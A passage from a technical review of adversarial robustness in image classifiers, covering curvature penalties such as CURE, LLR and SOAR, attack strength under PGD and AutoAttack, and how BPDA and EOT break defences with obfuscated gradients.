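They also checked for gradient masking. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack left it at 44.5%. PGD and SPSA reached similar gaps between the logits on nearly all of the 1,000 images compared. The SPSA result is weak evidence by itself, since SPSA had also failed against the rugged loss surfaces of logit pairing. The small effect of extra PGD steps is stronger evidence against masking, because extra steps had greatly reduced the accuracy of the released logit pairing model.

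Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a main reason why adversarial training works. The jump from 0.0% to 36.3% or more is good evidence that lower curvature contributes. But CURE was still 4 to 7 points behind adversarial training, a gap they attributed to either effects beyond second order or poorly chosen settings. The penalty also encourages smaller gradients, so it may have changed the slope as well as the curvature.

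### Measuring linearity across the whole radius

LLR replaces the second-order expansion with a direct comparison between the loss and a straight line. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the local linearity measure as the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere within the radius:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla L(x)\right|$$

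The measure detects both misleading shapes from the background section, where the gradient points in the wrong direction or is zero. In the sharply curved example, the line predicts a rise of 0.1 after the full step, but the loss falls by 0.15, so γ is 0.25. In the flat example, the line predicts no change, but the loss reaches 2.5 at the edge of the allowed range, so γ is 2.5 even though the Hessian is zero.

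A bound on the loss follows in one step. The change in loss is the change that the line predicts plus the line's error, and the error is at most γ. So for every δ within the radius:

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

Unlike CURE's theorem, this inequality does not assume that the loss is quadratic. Qin and colleagues turned its right-hand side into a training objective:

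$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\left|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^\top \nabla L(x)\right|\right]$$

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the linear approximation has the largest error, and λ and μ are weights. As in adversarial training, each update includes a small search for this perturbation, which starts at a random point within the radius and takes gradient steps to increase the error.

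Their motivation came from an adversarial training experiment in which they trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and tracked γ throughout. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and the networks ended with 0% robust accuracy. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

The penalty on γ also limits the slope, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. If the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by s for δ, it predicts a fall of s for −δ. The loss can fall by at most L(x), so the approximation is wrong by at least s − L(x) there. That error is at most γ, so s cannot exceed L(x) + γ. Qin and colleagues derived a different bound of this kind from a quadratic model of the loss. The separate slope term still helped in practice. Removing it lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3%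 on ImageNet.

### Can a near-linear loss hide adversarial examples?

Qin and colleagues argued that gradients cannot be masked if the loss is linear around the input. If the loss is exactly linear, one FGSM step reaches the highest loss within the radius. If the loss differs from its linear approximation by at most γ, FGSM comes within 2γ of the maximum, because the approximation can overestimate the loss at the FGSM point by up to γ and underestimate it at the true maximum by up to γ.

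Together, the bound on the loss and the limit on the slope imply that the loss never exceeds 2(L(x) + γ) within the radius. A misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so an image whose loss and γ are both 0.1 has no adversarial examples within that radius. A small γ therefore means real robustness, as long as γ is the true maximum over the whole radius.

That condition is demanding because a loss that is straight up to half the radius and steep beyond it still has a large γ. A penalty measured at a shorter distance would miss the steep part. Straightness is also harder to achieve over longer distances. On ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, LLR had 6.1% accuracy under attack and 51.2% on unaltered images, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues suspected that this radius is too large, since the attacks visibly erased objects and added parts of others.

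The more serious problem is that nobody can compute the maximum in γ exactly. The search for the maximum follows the difference between the gradient at the current point and the gradient at the original input. In the flat example, both gradients are zero over three quarters of the allowed range, so a search that starts there never moves and gives a γ of zero. A masked loss can therefore make the search for γ fail in the same way it makes an attack fail. Training draws a new random start each time it uses an image, but as with PGD, random starts are much less reliable in thousands of dimensions.

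One of Qin and colleagues' own experiments demonstrates the problem. They trained networks on the linearity penalty alone, with very short searches, and compared them with adversarial training of the same length:

| Training | Search steps | Unaltered images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.0% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.6% |
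| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.5% |

With a one-step search, LLR produced a network almost as vulnerable as an undefended one. With two steps the penalty worked, and the network's γ values were similar to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. Those values came from a 50-step gradient search, which could also have missed some violations of local linearity. The main evidence for LLR is therefore how its networks performed under attack.

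LLR saves training time by using a shorter search. For ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, it needed two steps, against 30 for adversarial training, and finished in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. It also reached 47.0% robust accuracy on the first 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 networks behind the headline results used 10 and 15 steps, so LLR saved much less time on that dataset.

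### Attacking each wrong class in turn

Ordinary PGD can fail even against a perfectly linear model, because it maximizes the loss, and the point with the highest loss may be classified correctly. With ten classes, for example, the model may classify one point correctly with a loss of 2 and misclassify another with a loss of 0.8. Using the margin loss avoids this problem, but the attack then pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may be one the attacker can never make the model predict.

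Gowal, Uesato and colleagues illustrated this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) with a model that has a single input number and three linear logits. Moving the input right brings one wrong class closer to the correct class without overtaking it, while moving left lets the other wrong class overtake the correct one. The margin loss rises towards both ends of the allowed range, so from half of all starting points PGD climbs to the right-hand end and stops at an input the model still classifies correctly. With two random starts, at least one succeeds 75% of the time.

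Their multi-targeted attack runs PGD once for each wrong class t, maximizing z_t − z_y. In the example, the run for the second wrong class always moves left and succeeds. For a linear model, each of these differences is linear, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck, and one of the runs finds an adversarial example if one exists. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had adversarial examples. The rate was 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach, which is more typical for a good classifier.

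That guarantee does not hold for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues could construct cases where ordinary PGD does better. In practice the attack was very strong, cutting the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% and that of TRADES to 53.07%, each within 0.01 points of what AutoAttack found the following year. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD uses the same idea. The attack needs one run per wrong class, which was so slow for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet that Qin and colleagues left it out there.

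### How Qin and colleagues tuned their evaluation

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues tuned the attack to give the lowest accuracy they could find. They maximized differences of logits instead of cross-entropy, and replaced the sign of the gradient with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel value, which consistently made the attack stronger. The untargeted version ran for 200 steps. Its step size was cut by a factor of ten after 100 steps and again after 150, and these cuts helped most on networks with masked gradients. The multi-targeted version took 200 steps from each of 20 random starts for each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 180 runs and up to 36,000 steps per image.

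They also retrained the competing methods on the same architecture, with the same schedule of learning rates. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a WideResNet with the smooth activation function softplus:

| Method | Unaltered images | 20-step sign attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
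| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

The ranking depended on the attack. Adversarial training came first under the two weaker attacks but fell behind both TRADES and LLR under the strongest. It lost 5.5 points between the untargeted and multi-targeted attacks, while LLR lost 2.1. Qin and colleagues thought this might indicate some gradient masking in ordinary adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues' example suggests another explanation, since an untargeted attack can move toward the wrong class even when every gradient is accurate.

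### The results under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested CURE's networks, which they got from its creators, and the public LLR network. Three columns give accuracy under individual attacks from the suite, and the last gives accuracy under all four:

| Network | Claimed | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
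| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR, WideResNet | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |

For CURE, AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD almost exactly reproduced the claimed figures. The shortfalls of 2.6 and 2.9 points came entirely from a targeted attack on the logits. The black-box Square Attack was far less effective than the gradient attacks on all three networks, whereas masked gradients tend to produce the opposite pattern. CURE's original evaluation was somewhat too weak, but the defence's gradients were useful to an attacker.

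Of the 49 models without random components, LLR was the only one whose claimed robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. The two figures differ by 0.03 points, or three test images. The claim held up partly because Qin and colleagues' evaluation used about 19 times as many gradient steps per image as AutoAttack's three white-box attacks. If they had instead reported the 56.44% from the common 20-step attack, AutoAttack would have lowered their claim by 3.6 points, more than it lowered CURE's.

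### Difficulties in reproducing the methods

AutoAttack confirmed that particular networks were robust, but it is less certain that others can train such networks. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) proposed a second-order penalty, covered in the next section, and wanted to compare it with CURE and LLR. They could not reproduce CURE's results with public code or their own implementation. For LLR, they relied on another group's failed attempt to reproduce the published results. They therefore compared SOAR with the figures in the original papers.

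Other groups have had more success. Qin and colleagues trained a smaller WideResNet with CURE that kept 45.43% accuracy under their multi-targeted attack, compared with 37.57% for the published network they tested. They credited such gains mostly to the learning rate schedule. The two teams shared a member, so the check was not fully independent. Later results with FGSM training by Abad Rocamora and colleagues also suggest that both penalties work and that the original figures depended on training details.

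### Recent evidence on curvature and smooth activations

The best recent support for CURE's starting point comes from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues searched for the closest boundary points around CIFAR-10 test images and measured the boundary's curvature there. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, and the flattening was strongest close to the images. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy on unaltered images did.

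An advantage of measuring boundary curvature, rather than the loss curvature that CURE penalizes, is that a saturated softmax cannot make the boundary look flatter than it is. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the loss and its Hessian but does not move the boundary. However, the comparison between training methods is a correlation, and it does not establish that flattening the boundary by other means would give the same protection.

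A smoother activation function is another way to influence curvature. Qin and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), because their theory requires a smooth loss. In their retrained networks, replacing ReLU with softplus raised the accuracy of adversarial training under the multi-targeted attack from 46.89% to 49.79%, while the accuracy of TRADES went from 50.84% to 50.53%.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the smoothness of activation functions using a parameter α that controls how sharply each function bends. The functions included softplus and Swish, both smooth alternatives to ReLU. Softplus is defined as (1/α) log(1 + e^{αx}), and its largest second derivative is α/4. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three adversarial training methods, including TRADES, and tested them with AutoAttack.

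Robust accuracy peaked when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side of that range. For softplus, this means an α between 16 and 40. Qin and colleagues used ordinary softplus, which has an α of 1 and a largest second derivative of only 0.25, far too smooth by this measure. The pattern held for two architectures, but each setting had only one training run.

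Their explanation also differs from CURE's. They argue that an activation with too little bend limits what the network can represent, while too much bend sharpens the loss as a function of the weights, which is linked to poorer performance on new images. They measured the lowest sharpness in the same range of 4 to 10. None of this involves curvature with respect to the input, so the result is not evidence for or against CURE.

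Much other recent work on input curvature has different aims. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, study attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. An attacker can manipulate these maps. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training with a larger learning rate lowers input curvature, and find that it makes gradient-based maps more stable. Explicit curvature penalties took about four times as long. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalizes the growth of higher derivatives on two small datasets and reports confidence scores that better match the model's accuracy.

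Curvature penalties have not replaced adversarial training on CIFAR-10. LLR ranked fifth of 25 models in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison at a radius of 8/255, and three of the four models ahead of it used additional data or pre-training. The top model reached 59.53% robust accuracy, which later models have exceeded. Habibi and colleagues reported in 2026 that adversarial training and purification still lead.

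## SOAR: a second-order penalty that hid much of its weakness

SOAR (second-order adversarial regularization) penalizes an estimate of how high the loss can rise within the perturbation radius. The estimate combines slope and curvature, so in principle it covers more than CURE, which only measures how much the gradient changes. Ma and colleagues introduced SOAR in *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization* (2020). One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 56.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 18.25% under a targeted attack on its logits.

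### From the worst-case loss to a penalty

Adversarial training searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. SOAR replaces the loss with its second-order Taylor expansion and bounds the maximum with a formula, so it needs no search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Without the last term, the problem is easy, because the largest possible value of gᵀδ is ε‖g‖₁ and the FGSM step reaches it. Adding ε‖g‖₁ to the ordinary loss gives the first-order version, FOAR, which penalizes only the gradient. FOAR is closely related to FGSM training, which uses the actual loss at the end of the same step instead of the predicted loss.

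The curvature term makes the problem much harder, because the maximum may lie at any corner of the allowed region. That region is a box with one dimension per pixel value, so for CIFAR-10 it has 2^3072 corners. Ma and colleagues avoid searching them in three steps. They first combine slope and curvature in a single matrix M, by adding a 1 to the end of δ:

$$g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top M v - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}\delta\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix}H & g\\ g^\top & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

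They then replace the box with the smallest ball that contains it. An image with d pixel values has corners at a distance of ε√d, so the squared length of v is at most dε² + 1. Within a ball, the largest value of vᵀMv depends only on the squared radius and the size of M's eigenvalues. The last step bounds the largest eigenvalue by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and estimates that norm from products of M with random vectors z:

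$$R(x) = \frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_z\|Mz\|_2$$

Computing Mz requires the Hessian only through its product with a vector, which a finite difference between two gradients can approximate, as in CURE.

The ball is much larger than the box in most directions. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker who changes a single pixel value can move the image by 0.031, but the ball extends 1.74 in every direction. Tests of ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 commonly use a radius of 0.5. The penalty is therefore much stricter than the threat model requires.

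The estimate in the last step can also be too low. The average length of Mz is never more than the Frobenius norm of M, and if M has only one nonzero eigenvalue, it is about 80% of that eigenvalue. SOAR's penalty is therefore not a strict upper bound even on the Taylor expansion, although it underestimates the eigenvalue term by at most about a fifth.

### A penalty that fades with confidence

Ma and colleagues used logistic regression to show how the penalty can fail. The model computes one score, s = wᵀx, and gives the positive class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With a label y of 1 or 0, the gradient of the loss is (p − y)w and the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. The largest rise that the second-order expansion allows within the box is:

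$$\varepsilon\,|p-y|\,\|w\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_1^2$$

The factor p − y is the residual, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. When the model is confident and correct, both p − y and p(1 − p) are close to zero, so the penalty nearly disappears even if the weights are large.

Suppose the correct class is positive, the score is 7 and the attacker can lower it by 10. The attack takes the score to −3, where the model is wrong and the loss is 3.05, but the formula, evaluated at the original input, predicts a rise of only 0.05. Doubling all the weights changes none of the model's decisions, but it reduces the predicted rise to 0.0002 while the true worst-case loss grows to 6.0. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the model more confident, which is also how defensive distillation flattened the loss.

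The proposed fix is to take one FGSM step and evaluate the penalty at the resulting adversarial point. In the example, this step brings the score to −3, where the residual is 0.95 and the penalty is about 11.8, over 200 times its value at the original input.

Their experiments showed that the repair was essential. With the penalty evaluated at the original images, the network's accuracy was 89.24% under a white-box attack but 2.86% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. An attacker could use those transferred examples, so the network's robust accuracy was at most 2.86%.

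The repair works perfectly in logistic regression because one step always reaches the worst point. A deep network can classify the point at the end of the FGSM step correctly and with high confidence but misclassify other points within the radius, as in catastrophic overfitting. The residual is then close to zero at the new point, so the penalty fades there too. Evaluating the penalty at an adversarial point makes this failure harder to produce, but still possible.

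### Results under different attacks

These are the results for a ResNet-10, a small network with ten layers, trained with the repaired version of SOAR on CIFAR-10 and attacked at a radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Access | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 56.06% |
| PGD, 50 restarts | White-box | 54.20% |
| SimBA | Black-box | 68.57% |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 35.94% |
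| PGD from AutoAttack, targeted DLR loss | White-box | 18.25% |

The first result nearly matched LLR's under a similar 20-step attack, although SOAR's network was much smaller. But switching to the targeted DLR attack lowered LLR's accuracy by less than 4 points and SOAR's by nearly 38.

Under the same attack, a ResNet-10 with ordinary adversarial training kept 38.99% accuracy, and one trained with FOAR kept 27.56%. FOAR, which has no curvature term, was 9 points more robust than SOAR. One possible reason is the constant 1 in the corner of M. The Frobenius norm of M is √(‖H‖² + 2‖g‖² + 1), which hardly changes when the gradient and Hessian are already small, so the penalty does little to reduce them further. FOAR's penalty is proportional to the gradient and does not have this problem. This explanation is based only on the formula, and an experiment would be needed to show how much the effect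 matters in a trained network.

### Why more steps and restarts missed the weakness

With extra steps and restarts, an attack searches longer but still tries to maximize cross-entropy. This helps when the loss surface has many low peaks where the search can stop, as it did with clean logit pairing. With SOAR, 50 restarts lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Restarts help little if the cross-entropy gradient is misleading or too small over most of the allowed region, because most new starting points have the same problem.

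The black-box test had a similar weakness. SimBA changes the image along one randomly chosen direction at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss depends on the same probability, and when the model is very confident, a useful change may barely affect that probability. SimBA is also slow and needs many queries. Accuracy under SimBA was 68.57%, higher than under white-box PGD. This is normal for a network without masked gradients, but also for any network that faces a weak black-box attack.

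Square Attack changes square patches and, in its standard form, evaluates each change by differences between logits. Although it uses no gradients, it reduced accuracy 18 points further than PGD with 50 restarts, which is direct evidence of gradient masking.

The attack that did the most damage differed from PGD in two ways. It used the DLR loss, which does not flatten as the logits grow, and it aimed at each wrong class in turn. The SOAR results alone do not separate these two effects, but Croce and Hein measured both on other CIFAR-10 defences with a similar gap. All three columns use AutoAttack's version of PGD at a radius of 8/255:

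| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 62.03% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69.36% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 67.77% | 36.58% | 29.73% |

Changing the loss lowered accuracy by 13 to 31 points, and targeting lowered it by another 7 to 12. All three defences are variants of adversarial training without a second-order penalty, so this weakness is not unique to SOAR. Square Attack left these networks with 59% to 67% accuracy, so it would not have exposed the weakness in them.

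Ordinary PGD on cross-entropy was also stronger with larger steps, leaving the feature scattering network with 67.38% accuracy when each step was a tenth of the radius but 57.31% when it was twice the radius. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, and think it works better than small steps on these networks because the defences have distorted the loss.

### How Ma and colleagues explained the gap

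Ma and colleagues suggested, among other explanations, that SOAR overfits to attacks based on cross-entropy and that it relies partly on gradient masking. The first explanation is plausible because every part of the method uses cross-entropy. The penalty is built from the derivatives of that loss, and training uses the loss's gradient to select the point at which it evaluates the penalty. Training therefore does not directly target the differences between logits that determine the label.

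The Square Attack result settles the second, at least for PGD on cross-entropy. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network can mask its gradients by overfitting to one loss. The DLR attack succeeded, so the gradients of the logits must have remained useful. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD would help identify the cause. If accuracy then fell sharply, excessive confidence would be the main problem, as it was for the network by Atzmon and colleagues. If it did not, the cross-entropy gradient would point the wrong way even where it is large enough to follow.

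Another possible cause is that the Taylor expansion is inaccurate at the distances an attacker can reach. This could explain why SOAR is weaker than adversarial training, but it would not by itself explain why the choice of loss matters so much.

Ma and colleagues also argued that SOAR should not count as a failed defence. Its 18.25% accuracy is well above the almost zero accuracy an undefended network would keep at this radius. But this figure comes from a single attack, so it is only an upper bound, and both FOAR and adversarial training did better. Their own ℓ2 results further weaken the argument, because at a radius of 1.74 SOAR kept only 0.97% accuracy, compared with 22.00% for adversarial training. The ball in SOAR's derivation has this same radius, so the penalty failed to protect the region it was designed to cover. SOAR is best described as giving some robustness, but much less than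 PGD on cross-entropy suggested and less than simpler methods provide.

### JARN: a weak attack more than a masked gradient

A large drop in accuracy under AutoAttack does not always mean that a defence's gradients were misleading. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) proposed a penalty on the appearance of the input gradient, which they call the Jacobian. Plotted as an image, the gradient of an adversarially trained network often resembles the object in the photograph, while that of an ordinary network looks like noise. Their method, JARN, trains a network so that its gradient looks like an image, in the hope that this will make the network robust.

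It does so with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. A small adaptor layer adjusts the pixel values of the classifier's input gradient, and the discriminator compares the result with training images. The classifier learns to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator at the same time.

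The theory behind this is weak. Chan and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for a linear approximation of the network, which bounds the distance to the decision boundary in terms of how well the gradient aligns with the image:

$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{C}{\|g\|}$$

Here ρ is the approximate distance, α the alignment, C a constant and g the gradient of the difference between the top two logits. This is an upper bound, so better alignment allows a larger distance but does not guarantee one. The theorem is also about the logits, whereas JARN shapes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

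These were the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with seven-step adversarial training for comparison:

| Attack | JARN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.2% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 27.6% | 47.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 15.5% | 45.9% |

JARN's accuracy nearly halved each time the number of steps doubled, so 20 steps were too few. Croce and Hein retrained the network with the published code and reduced its accuracy to 0.26% with AutoAttack. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone reduced it to 2.06%, and ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts reduced it to 1.89%. With JARN, unlike SOAR, an attacker could expose almost all of the weakness without changing the loss.

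Chan and colleagues tested for masking by attacking JARN with examples made on other networks. Accuracy on examples from a second JARN network was 17.4%, slightly higher than the 15.5% under the white-box attack, and they concluded that JARN's robustness did not come from masked gradients. The comparison supports that conclusion but does not show whether the white-box attack had run long enough. JARN's loss surface slowed the search, as the released logit pairing model's had. It also made two parts of AutoAttack fail, leaving accuracy at 58.13% under FAB and 71.43% under Square Attack. A black-box test like Square Attack would therefore have made JARN look robust.

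JARN combined with one-step adversarial training scored 46.7% under 20-step PGD, slightly more than adversarial training alone, and took less than half as long per epoch. But its accuracy fell by 5.1 points between 10 and 20 steps, compared with 1.4 for adversarial training, so 20 steps may also have been too few. The claimed 98.1% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 also needs a stronger test, because no MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison kept more than 93.96% at that radius.

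### A quadratic bound in the logits

Later work on second-order information, including SORA by Teymourian and colleagues, has usually used AutoAttack.

A more recent relative of SOAR avoids the fading penalty by expanding the loss in the logits instead of the input. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy is a simple function of the logits, whose second derivative in any direction never exceeds ½. If Δz is the change in the logits that a perturbation causes, p the vector of probabilities on the clean image and y the label vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then:

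$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \Delta z^\top (p-y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta z\|_2^2$$

This holds exactly for any network, however sharply its loss curves as the input changes, because the formula uses the actual logits at the perturbed image. The middle term still shrinks when the model is confident, but the last one does not. In the logistic example, suppose the two logits change from 7 and 0 to 2 and 5. The score again falls from 7 to −3, and the true loss is again 3.05. The quadratic bound is 12.5, compared with SOAR's penalty of 0.05 at the clean input. The bound is far too high, but training with it strongly penalizes the change in logits.

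However, the inequality limits the loss only at the perturbation used in training. An existing attack finds that perturbation, and if the attack is poor, the bound does not cover the worst point. The last term is also the same kind of penalty as adversarial logit pairing, so it could in principle reward a network for misleading the attack.

You and Lee added the bound to several training methods on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks at 8/255 with 50-step PGD from ten starts and with AutoAttack. Each entry gives robust accuracy without and then with the bound:

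| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD training | 51.82% → 53.39% | 48.33% → 49.91% |
| GradAlign | 47.74% → 50.82% | 45.75% → 47.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.36% → 49.60% | 45.17% → 47.00% |
| ELLE-A | 45.57% → 48.86% | 43.52% → 45.51% |
| FGSM with universal perturbations | 51.83% → 52.77% | 47.75% → 47.76% |
| FGSM with random start | 44.66% → 41.54% | 43.34% → 38.48% |

For ten-step PGD training, the gain was the same under PGD and AutoAttack, which suggests the improvement is real. For the single-step methods that improved, PGD overstated the gain by up to 1.5 points. With universal perturbations, where each attack starts from one of a few patterns that fool the network on many images, the gain disappeared under AutoAttack. These discrepancies are much smaller than SOAR's, but here too PGD gave the more favourable results.

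The bound made random-start FGSM training worse, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.32% to 71.13%. You and Lee think that random-start FGSM often produces poor adversarial examples, and that the bound then smooths the loss in the wrong places. They also found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input was generally smaller with the bound, based on 1,000 test images. Even so, TRADES, which they trained without the bound, had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in their CIFAR-10 comparison, at 50.16%.

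## k-winners-take-all and other defences with broken gradients

In logit pairing, TRADES and SOAR, masked gradients were a side effect of training. Other defences include a component that always breaks the gradient, such as a rounding step or random resizing of the image. Athalye and colleagues, who call the resulting gradients obfuscated, examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

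### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues sorted the defences by how the gradient breaks:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Numerical instability can have the same effect.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one random choice can be wrong for the next.
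- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that cleans the image in many repeated passes. The gradient is a product of the derivatives of every stage, so if each of 100 stages halves it, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Each of the three kinds of broken gradient has its own remedy. The remedies change only how the attacker computes a direction to move in and leave the defended model unchanged.

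### A stand-in on the backward pass

For shattered gradients, the remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, which evaluates the network, but swaps the broken step for a similar differentiable function on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Many defences clean the image with a function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Since g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in for g is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. With L as the loss of the classifier behind g, this gives:

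$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The pixel is 0.52 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05. Near this point, the classifier's loss on a rounded value u is 0.1 + 20(u − 0.5), and with two classes it misclassifies the input once the loss passes 0.69. The pixel rounds to 0.5, so the loss is 0.1. After a tiny change, the pixel still rounds to 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

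BPDA also rounds the pixel to 0.5 on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it ignores the rounding and uses the classifier's slope at 0.5, which is 20. With steps of 0.02, the attack moves to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, so the loss stays at 0.1. The estimated slope is still 20, so the attack moves on to 0.56. That rounds to 0.6, the loss jumps to 2.1 and the model makes an error.

The forward pass has to keep the rounding. An attacker who removed it from both passes would compute a loss of 0.9 at the input 0.54 and stop there, although the real model still gets it right. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the broken step on both passes was much less effective for one defence and completely ineffective for another.

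BPDA works in this example because the classifier behind the rounding step is smooth, so its slope at 0.5 predicts its loss at 0.6 well. BPDA can also help when a step has a derivative but it is useless.

### Averaging and changing variables

For stochastic gradients, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attack maximizes the average loss over all the transformations the defence might choose. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

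$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(t(x))\right]$$

An attacker can draw several random transformations at each step and average the gradients. Ten draws were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off random units in the network.

Another defence resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it with a border of random width. Its designers considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of choices, left the model with 32.8% accuracy. But EOT has to sample only some of the roughly 12,500 combinations of size and padding. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack had to fool the model ten times out of ten to count as successful.

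Reparameterization is a way to attack defences that clean an image through a long computation g. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that g leaves unchanged. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attacker can search over z without differentiating g.

Defense-GAN is the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image and altered many of them, so this attack failed. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

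### What remained of the nine defences

Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under its own threat model, so the figures below are not directly comparable. Most of the attacks used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. The radius for cascade adversarial training was about half that, and the attacks on input transformations and Defense-GAN were measured in ℓ2 distance.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Dataset | Accuracy left |
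|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
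| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

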